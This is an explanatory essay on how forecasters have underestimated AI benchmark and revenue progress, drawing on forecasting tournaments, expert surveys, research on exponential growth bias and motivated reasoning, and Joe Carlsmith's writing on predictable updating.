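The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, but it did so in the first year. Steinhardt had thought even the forecast was surprisingly fast. At least one person had told his group, which created MATH, that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond machine learning.

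Almost all of that rise came from a single model, Google's Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Its result came out on the day the forecasts were due to be judged, and if it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate.

The contest may have made the forecasters look worse than they were, because the prizes were small and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which faced no such limits. Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

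The next round of forecasts went better. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) he compared them with the results. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus, which combines many users' predictions, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again gave a range for MMLU that was far too low. Their median was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining two models available at the time would already have scored 74.2%.

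### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The table shows how likely each group had considered the AI results that occurred, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

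| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters were more surprised than the experts every time. Their early forecasts on MATH, which didn't account for Minerva, were even lower. Steinhardt notes that they gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be 55% or lower. The experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

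Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation.

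General pessimism about technology cannot explain the low forecasts for AI, because forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

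### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. This group seemed more likely than most to overestimate progress.

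| Quantity | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
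| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Some people therefore forecast from much lower scores than others.

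The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini had already beaten the median human expert by the middle of the year on the five RE-Bench tasks that METR ran. The worst benchmark miss was on Cybench. From the forecasters' explanations, Epoch AI thinks that some did not extrapolate the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

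Forecasts about AI's effects outside benchmarks were less accurate. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They were more confident that it would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, and they were right. Public concern about technology rose less than they expected, and revenue was nearly twice their median forecast.

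### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. Many of its questions extend to 2030 or 2040, but some forecasts have already proved too low.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. However, the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. One reader pointed out that the earlier models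 had each solved only one problem, but three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added less than the jump in scores suggests.

The panel forecast METR's time horizon in April and May 2026. When the survey opened, the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast for December and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

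In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares more of the panel's forecasts with later results. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Todd gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53% instead of 33%, but the experts' forecast for 2026 was much too low on either figure.

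The largest misses were in mathematics. In an early survey, only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to come close to the maximum score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. That same month, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If the proof holds up, it came about 28 years earlier than the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024.

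Panelists have raised their expectations only slightly. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026, the median expert still did not expect AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work until around 2050, assuming it happens this century.

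### What forecasters got right or put too early

The best evidence that experts can forecast AI well comes from a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. She asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur or folding laundry as well as the best humans. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the answers and found that the researchers had put six milestones too early and six too late. They predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and were exactly right. Only one result was outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

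Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions and mostly different researchers, and this time the forecasts looked very inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came late. The researchers did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

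The earliest date the researchers gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late when Alexander graded them in 2023. That makes the count of nine early and none late less damning than it sounds. The size of the errors is harder to excuse, because eight of the nine milestones arrived when the researchers had given AI less than a 10% chance of having reached them by then. With 32 milestones, about three such surprises would be normal.

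Alexander doubts that the first group had any special insight. The second survey came six years after the first, but the typical predicted date was only three years later. This suggests that many researchers were partly choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, whatever year it was. In 2016 those numbers happened to be about right. The 2016 group also gave very different answers to two versions of nearly the same question. They expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061, but not to be able to automate every occupation until 2138.

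The even split in the 2016 results may not last either, because the researchers expected some milestones to take decades. They predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If the proofs hold up, that forecast was about 40 years too late.

Metaculus has a better record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Users did much better than a simple formula that estimates an event's likelihood from how often it has happened before. Their advantage on AI questions was about 70% as large as on all questions, which could mean that AI is harder to predict or just that these particular questions were harder. The site's forecasts have sometimes moved too little. After the 2022 result on MATH, its forecast for an AI winning gold at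 the Mathematical Olympiad moved from about ten years away to about seven, but AI systems reached that standard in three.

Some well-informed people have also moved their dates later. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 forecasters judged progress to have been about two-thirds as fast as they expected. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed plausible. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, as significantly better than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 as better than expected even after those two.

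Forecasters have generally been right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Company leaders have tended to be too optimistic. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd estimates that what AI executives expected within six months has generally taken six to 18 months.

Even the time horizon forecasts may be too high as estimates of how much work AI can do inside a company. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks at work than METR's trend suggests. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or AI 2027 predicted. The panelists who underestimated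 AI's results on METR's benchmark could therefore have had a fairly accurate picture of its usefulness at work.

### How much of this is exponential growth bias?

Exponential growth bias cannot explain why Hypermind's forecasters famously underestimated progress on MATH. A score out of 100 cannot keep growing by a constant factor, and the forecasters accounted for compounding anyway. Starting from 6.9%, they predicted 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the next four years, multiplying the score by between 1.5 and 1.8 each time. This is a reasonable exponential curve, but Minerva nearly reached their four-year forecast within one year. Following the published trend would have made their forecast worse, since the paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger.

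The bias can still affect forecasts of benchmark scores when the scores are low. Todd, who writes about AI trends for a living, says he had not fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%, which is the same error that psychologists find in the laboratory. The doubling pattern stops at higher scores, because a score of 60% cannot double.

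Revenue and spending can grow exponentially for years, so they make a better test. But the revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey covered only one year, which left little compounding to neglect. The forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total by the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But respondents mainly assumed too low a growth rate. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion.

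The 2022 tournament also produced forecasts of spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91% growth a year. Superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, and experts 6% to 20%. Someone who accepted Epoch AI's range but added the same amount every year instead of compounding would make a forecast equivalent to compound growth of 18% to 30% a year over eight years, still well above the superforecasters' answers. Over 28 years, to 2050, the equivalent would be only 9% to 12%. Neglecting compounding could therefore explain most of the gap between the superforecasters and Epoch AI in a very long forecast, but not in one for 2030. The superforecasters may also have expected spending to level off.

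### Other explanations

New methods explain more of the missed benchmark forecasts. Before the 2023 results, Steinhardt listed several ways scores on MATH might improve and guessed that some of them would work. Most did, and scores also rose because bigger models were trained on more data, which he had forgotten to list. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% in a single announcement. Forecasters can't list every future method, but they can allow for some they haven't thought of.

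Forecasters also had hardly any trend to extend, because in 2021 only a couple of models had published results on MATH. Other benchmarks could have given some warning. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. A forecaster who knew of such cases should have given 50% on MATH a better chance, even if they didn't predict it.

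Caution seems to have played a part too. In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. That was sensible given his uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. Superforecasters may have had a stronger reason for caution, since predicting little or no change works well on most of the questions they answer. That approach beat most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but it would lead to large errors on the few questions where change is fast.

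The record may also exaggerate how bad the forecasts were. People build benchmarks from problems that AI cannot yet solve, then write about the benchmarks it solves quickly, so MATH became famous among forecasters while Angry Birds did not. The Persuasion Tournament and LEAP reduce this selection effect by fixing their questions in advance. Even there, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, while a forecast of high scores in 2030 cannot be proved too high until then. MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad also all depended on progress in language models, so underestimating that progress once would produce several misses.

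LEAP's forecasts of the METR time horizon avoid some of these difficulties, because the quantity is exponential and has a published trend. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours on 31 December requires a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. The doubling time that fits METR's 50% horizon since 2023 is about 129 days, which would have given a forecast of nearly six hours. Todd forecast six hours, so he apparently used the faster trend. The typical expert's forecast for this year's horizon is therefore consistent with compounding correctly but using an outdated growth rate.

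The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. With a seven-month doubling time, the experts' forecast for December would lead to eight hours around September 2027. A straight line from 1.5 hours through 3.4 hours would get there about a year later. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which fits the straight line. The experts' median was 2030, which is slower than even linear growth. The experts' median forecasts therefore followed METR's older trend for eight months and then fell far below it, though the medians come from separate questions, so no single expert need have held both views.

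## Why can someone accept a trend and still not believe where it leads?

A person who accepts a trend can still get its result wrong, either by miscalculating it or by seeing the correct figure and not believing it. A calculator fixes only the first problem. Disbelief may partly explain why the LEAP experts' longer-range forecasts were so low.

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, Meikle (2018) tried to study both errors. He proposed that people underestimate exponential growth, so they don't realise how fast AI is improving, and that they also resist the implications because many are unpleasant. Psychologists call this kind of resistance motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would prefer. Meikle ran six studies, all with Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments.

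### Getting the number wrong

One of the studies was a simple test of compounding. Each of the 455 participants imagined putting $1 in a bank at one of six yearly growth rates, then guessed, without calculating, what it would be worth after 20 and 40 years.

| Growth per year | Correct value after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct value after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
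| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8×10^21 | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7×10^15 | 99% | $1.3×10^31 | 95% |

At 50% growth, the median guess for year 40 was about $135. Straight-line growth would give $21, so the typical person allowed for some compounding but still guessed too low by a factor of about 80,000. Meikle accepts that this is weak evidence about people who can do the calculation, as anyone forecasting a real technology can.

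People can also misjudge what computers can already do. In a September 2017 survey, 213 people estimated when computers or robots would manage 12 tasks, including four that the surveyor counted as already done. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people thought each would never happen. One of the four was beating a professional at poker, which a program called Libratus had done earlier that year. Someone who hasn't heard about the poker match will get this wrong however well they understand exponential growth, so the result is better evidence of ignorance about current technology than of exponential growth bias.

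### Seeing the right number and doubting it

In his central experiment, Meikle asked 802 participants how computers compare with humans in intelligence today, with options ranging from humans being a million times more intelligent to computers being a million times more intelligent. Participants then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year: 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%. Meikle used these two answers to calculate how computers would compare with humans in 50 years, so participants didn't have to do the compounding themselves. For example, someone who chose humans being 1,000 times more intelligent and a growth rate of 50% was told that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated how much they agreed with their own result, from 1 to 7.

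Some participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Few people mind if computers overtake chimpanzees, so Meikle expected more agreement in that group, especially when growth was fast.

| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Humans | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All 802 participants | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| The 318 who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 |

Both differences were small, though statistically significant and in the direction he expected. Whether the question was about humans or chimpanzees explained about 1% of the variation in ratings among all participants and 3% in the high-growth group.

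All four averages are also above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The typical high-growth participant who was asked about humans leaned slightly towards agreeing that computers would be vastly more intelligent than people. If most participants had accepted the premises and rejected the result, the average would have been well below 4. So participants mildly accepted the result on average, but were a little more reluctant when it was unwelcome.

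Participants who chose high growth rates provide the better test. At 1% a year, computers improve by a factor of only 1.6 in 50 years, so participants who had put humans ahead learned that humans would stay ahead, and had nothing unpleasant to reject. At 50% or more, computers overtake humans even if humans start a million times ahead. But participants chose their growth rate after Meikle assigned them to the human or chimpanzee group. The assignment may have affected that choice, so the high-growth participants in the two groups could have differed before they saw any result.

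Someone could also accept the trend and doubt where it leads without any wishful thinking. Participants chose a current growth rate, but Meikle extended it for 50 years. A participant might expect AI to improve quickly until it is about as capable as the people whose work it learns from, and then slow down. That person would agree that computers will far surpass chimpanzees but disagree that they will far surpass humans.

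The intelligence scale is also a problem, because it is unclear what it would mean for a computer to be a thousand times more intelligent than a person, and participants had no option to answer that the two were roughly equal. Meikle concedes that some may not have thought of human and computer intelligence as the same kind of thing. Participants were also paid ten cents for the survey. Choosing a growth rate from a list under those conditions is a much weaker commitment than an AI researcher's acceptance of a trend they have followed for years.

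Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024) later reported two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, people rejected unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The release also quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. This may be a transcription error, but people who know about exponential growth bias do still show it.

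### Do people reject results because they are unwelcome?

Two of Meikle's other experiments compared pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. In one, 639 people rated their agreement with four forecasts, such as computers and robots being able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. One group read only the forecasts. A second group also read a pleasant consequence of each forecast, such as freedom for people to pursue their passions, and a third read an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the forecasts alone. Adding an unpleasant consequence lowered it to 3.66, while adding a pleasant one left it almost unchanged at 4.15.

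The added consequences differed in plausibility as well as pleasantness. One forecast was that only self-driving cars would be on the road by 2040. In the pleasant version, people could sleep or watch films in their cars, which follows almost automatically. In the unpleasant version, people would no longer be allowed to drive. That would also require a change in the law, so an unbiased person could find it less likely.

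The last experiment has the same weakness. Researchers told 909 people that computers would either help humans with essentially all jobs, bringing prosperity, or replace them in essentially all jobs, bringing poverty. Agreement averaged 4.09 for help and 3.48 for replacement. But helping with a job is much easier than doing all of it, so people had a good reason to think replacement was less likely, whether or not they disliked the idea.

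This experiment also varied the speed of change. Participants read that the number of jobs affected by computers would rise by a fixed 50,000 a year, reaching essentially all jobs by 4516, by 10% a year, reaching them by 2101, or by 50% a year, reaching them by 2055. (The last date is wrong, since 50% growth from Meikle's starting figure would get there by 2038.) Agreement was 3.99 for the slowest version and 3.63 for the fastest. Meikle had expected fast growth to make people especially reluctant to accept the bad outcome, but found no significant sign of this. The date mattered little. Even with about 2,500 years to go, people were on average neutral, so much of their doubt must have concerned the outcome itself.

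The motive is still plausible, particularly when a forecast involves death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, draws on research into how people react to reminders of their own death. It argues that such reminders make people anxious and defensive, which leads them to minimise, avoid or reject the message. If so, people could resist warnings of an AI catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

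Motivated reasoning can also lead people to forecast dates that are too early. Meikle points out that AI experts may be too optimistic about the problems they are working on because they want to solve them. The bias is therefore not a reason to move every forecast earlier.

### What the public expects

Meikle put questions from two earlier expert surveys to 388 people and found that they expected powerful AI sooner than the experts did. He had predicted that they would expect it later, as they should if people generally resisted the idea.

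| Median date | Laypeople, 2017 | Experts, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 2045 |
| 90% chance of the same | 2055 | 2075 |
| 50% chance of a computer passing a one-hour Turing test (convincing a questioner in typed conversation that it may be human) | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of the same | 2050 | 2075 |

The comparison is rough because the experts answered several years earlier, and Meikle didn't have the data to test whether the differences were significant. But later evidence points the same way. *Public opinion on AI safety* describes a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, in which the median American expected human-level AI and superintelligence within five years.

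Someone who answers "five years" when a survey asks when AI will transform society hasn't necessarily thought about what life would be like afterward. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, acknowledges that it is unclear how informed such guesses are.

People do seem to expect less for their own jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the research.

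| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less (people who use AI at work, for tasks it suits) | 26% | 59% |

The gap between 39% and 5% resembles a 2018 Gallup poll, cited by Meikle, in which most Americans thought AI would eliminate jobs but not their own. Travis M. reports a similar pattern of concern in *What's scaring people about AI?*, where 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society.

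This could be motivated reasoning, but the two expectations are consistent. An AI system might make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do most of a nurse's or electrician's work. People also know the awkward parts of their own jobs but can't see those parts of other people's jobs.

Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was very similar in the two groups. Staff expect AI to be able to do more, but this result suggests that the public is no more reluctant to accept what would follow. Staff may expect more because they get more out of AI at work, or because people with high expectations are more likely to join an AI company.

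### Do shorter timelines change people's minds?

If a result feels unreal because it is far away, giving people an earlier date should make them more concerned. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups each read a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060) by which experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. A control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their concerns and preferred policies.

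Reading an earlier date generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The three groups together were somewhat more concerned than the control group, but separately, only the group that read 2060 was significantly more worried about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away.

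If that explanation is right, people rejected the forecast itself rather than accepting it and rejecting what follows. Their estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly changed, so they had not adopted the experts' dates. They had also read a prediction without seeing the trend behind it. The experiment therefore shows that an early date alone doesn't persuade people, but it doesn't show whether they would believe a conclusion they had worked out themselves.

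Technical knowledge doesn't make people much easier to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year in a relevant job. Participants rated statements about AI as a priority before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly.

Opinion has shifted somewhat in the years since Menon and Zhang's experiment. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports Pew Research polls in which the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and from 63% to 73% among people under 30. During those years people could see and use much better AI systems, which may have persuaded them more than reading a paragraph about such systems would.

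### Why does meeting a system change what people expect?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how this happened to him in "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023). By then he had worked on the risk of an AI catastrophe for more than five years. He knew about scaling laws, the regular way models improve with more compute and data. He expected language models to get better fast, but he was still surprised when he tried the newest ones.

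Carlsmith distinguishes between the probability a person states and their gut-level expectation, which is what they would be unsurprised to see. His clearest example is from April 2023, when researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters living in a small simulated town, where they arranged a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith saw a picture of the town and suddenly felt it was more likely that we live in a simulation. Yet the paper contained almost nothing he didn't already expect, since a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed.

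Carlsmith thinks people often accept a forecast without picturing what it describes. He had used Siri and could easily have imagined a much smarter version, but when he thought about future AI he imagined almost nothing. His friend Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, uses the Second World War as an example. The war was abstract in 1935 only because it hadn't happened yet. Carlsmith also mentions young soldiers who would have agreed beforehand that the trenches would be awful and that friends would die, but who were still unprepared for it.

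It is reasonable for people to change their minds somewhat when they first see a new AI system. Someone who was 80% sure that a model would be this good is now 100% sure, and they may also learn details that benchmark scores could not have shown. Only a change beyond what this new information justifies suggests a mistake. People can also react too little. Carlsmith notes that life goes on as usual after an AI system passes a long-awaited test, so it is easy to conclude that this can't be the dramatic event everyone had in mind.

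### The rule for expected changes of mind

Probability theory limits how far people can expect their own views to move. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. For an event A and a trend T that either holds or breaks,

P(A) = P(T) · P(A if T holds) + P(not T) · P(A if T breaks)

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI will take over most programming by 2030. They also think today's trends have a 60% chance of holding until 2028, and they would raise their estimate to 90% if the trends hold. That case contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to their overall 60%, so the case where the trends break must contribute the remaining 0.06. Since that case has a 40% chance, their estimate would have to drop to 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15, or 15%, if the trends break. If they would stay near 60% instead, their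 estimate should already be above 60%.

Suppose another person also gives the trends a 60% chance of holding, and agrees that they would be at 90% in 2028 if the trends held, but says 20% today. These numbers are inconsistent, because 60% of 90% is already 54%. To fix this, they can raise the 20%, decide that the trends are less likely to hold, or decide that 90% would be an overreaction. The rule can reveal a conflict between accepting a trend and doubting its result, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

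A person should also never think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 5% thought they had a 60% chance of later being at 10%, those cases alone would contribute 6 percentage points to the average of their possible future probabilities, which should equal their current 5%.

Carlsmith broke this rule himself in 2021, when he published a 5% estimate for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once such AI existed. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

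The rule does allow people to predict the direction in which their views will probably change. The first forecaster above has a 60% chance of going up by 30 points and a 40% chance of going down by 45, so the expected change is zero. Carlsmith borrows another example from Grace, about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably see no sign there, and your risk will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe can expect to become a little more worried as it gets closer, but can't expect to jump to 50%.

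A long run of forecast revisions in one direction is therefore suspicious, though it proves nothing. If a forecaster has a 60% chance of revising upward after each major model release, and the revisions are independent, the chance of five upward revisions in a row is about 8%.

The rule also assumes that the later judgment will be sound. A person with a fear of flying knows they will feel certain of a crash once on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because that person will have seen more, but he calls this a judgment call. If an earlier estimate was too low, he thinks it is best to admit it and move to the right one at once, however large the change, rather than keep the old one just to look consistent.

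### Could the gut-level doubt be right?

A feeling that a forecast can't be true may reflect evidence that the argument leaves out. A person may have heard many confident predictions that failed, or sense a weak step they can't yet identify. Someone who couldn't believe in 2018 where OpenAI's compute trend would lead by 2025 would have been right. Carlsmith spent years treating his lack of fear as an important signal about AI risk. He still thinks that people who don't feel or act on what they claim to believe should stop and ask why, and should be wary of anyone who urges them to ignore their instincts.

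He now gives those instincts less weight because they failed to anticipate things he had correctly predicted by reasoning. He also compares them with how people feel about death. Most people live without any vivid sense that they will die, and this is no evidence that they won't. A feeling of doubt is evidence against a forecast only if the person would be less likely to have it if the forecast were true. If they would feel equally doubtful about any future very different from the present, their doubt is no evidence against this one.

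Trying to feel a belief more strongly can also do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student replying to Carlsmith wrote that when he came to feel his beliefs about AI as well as hold them, he became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, postponed exams and thought less clearly. This is one person's experience, and he says it may not apply to others because he had a history of obsessive rumination, had other difficulties at the time, and had begun to feel the certainty of his own death in the same period. Another commenter knew of others whose mental health had suffered after they took pessimistic views about AI to heart.

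Carlsmith answered that what a person should believe and how they should live with the belief are separate questions, and that both matter. The student agreed, and didn't suggest that anyone change their beliefs to feel better. His advice was for people who, like him, can already act on a conclusion without feeling it, and who may be vulnerable if they try to. He thought his views on AI safety had improved slightly, but not enough to justify what he went through.

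## Does reasoning one step at a time make a distant forecast easier to believe?

Breaking a forecast into steps can greatly change people's answers, at least when they already know the growth rate. In an experiment from March 2020, people who estimated the spread of Covid-19 in five short steps expected nearly three times as many cases as people who estimated the final number directly. There is much less evidence about forecasts of AI, where every step is uncertain and depends on the one before.

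### Five doublings in five steps

The experiment is the last of three in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and told them all how many cases the United States had and that the number was doubling every three days. One group then directly estimated the number of cases 15 days later, and the other did so after estimating the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12.

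The number doubled five times in fifteen days, so the correct answer was 32 times the starting number. People who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher on average (2.7 times as high) than people who did not. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from how they used it.

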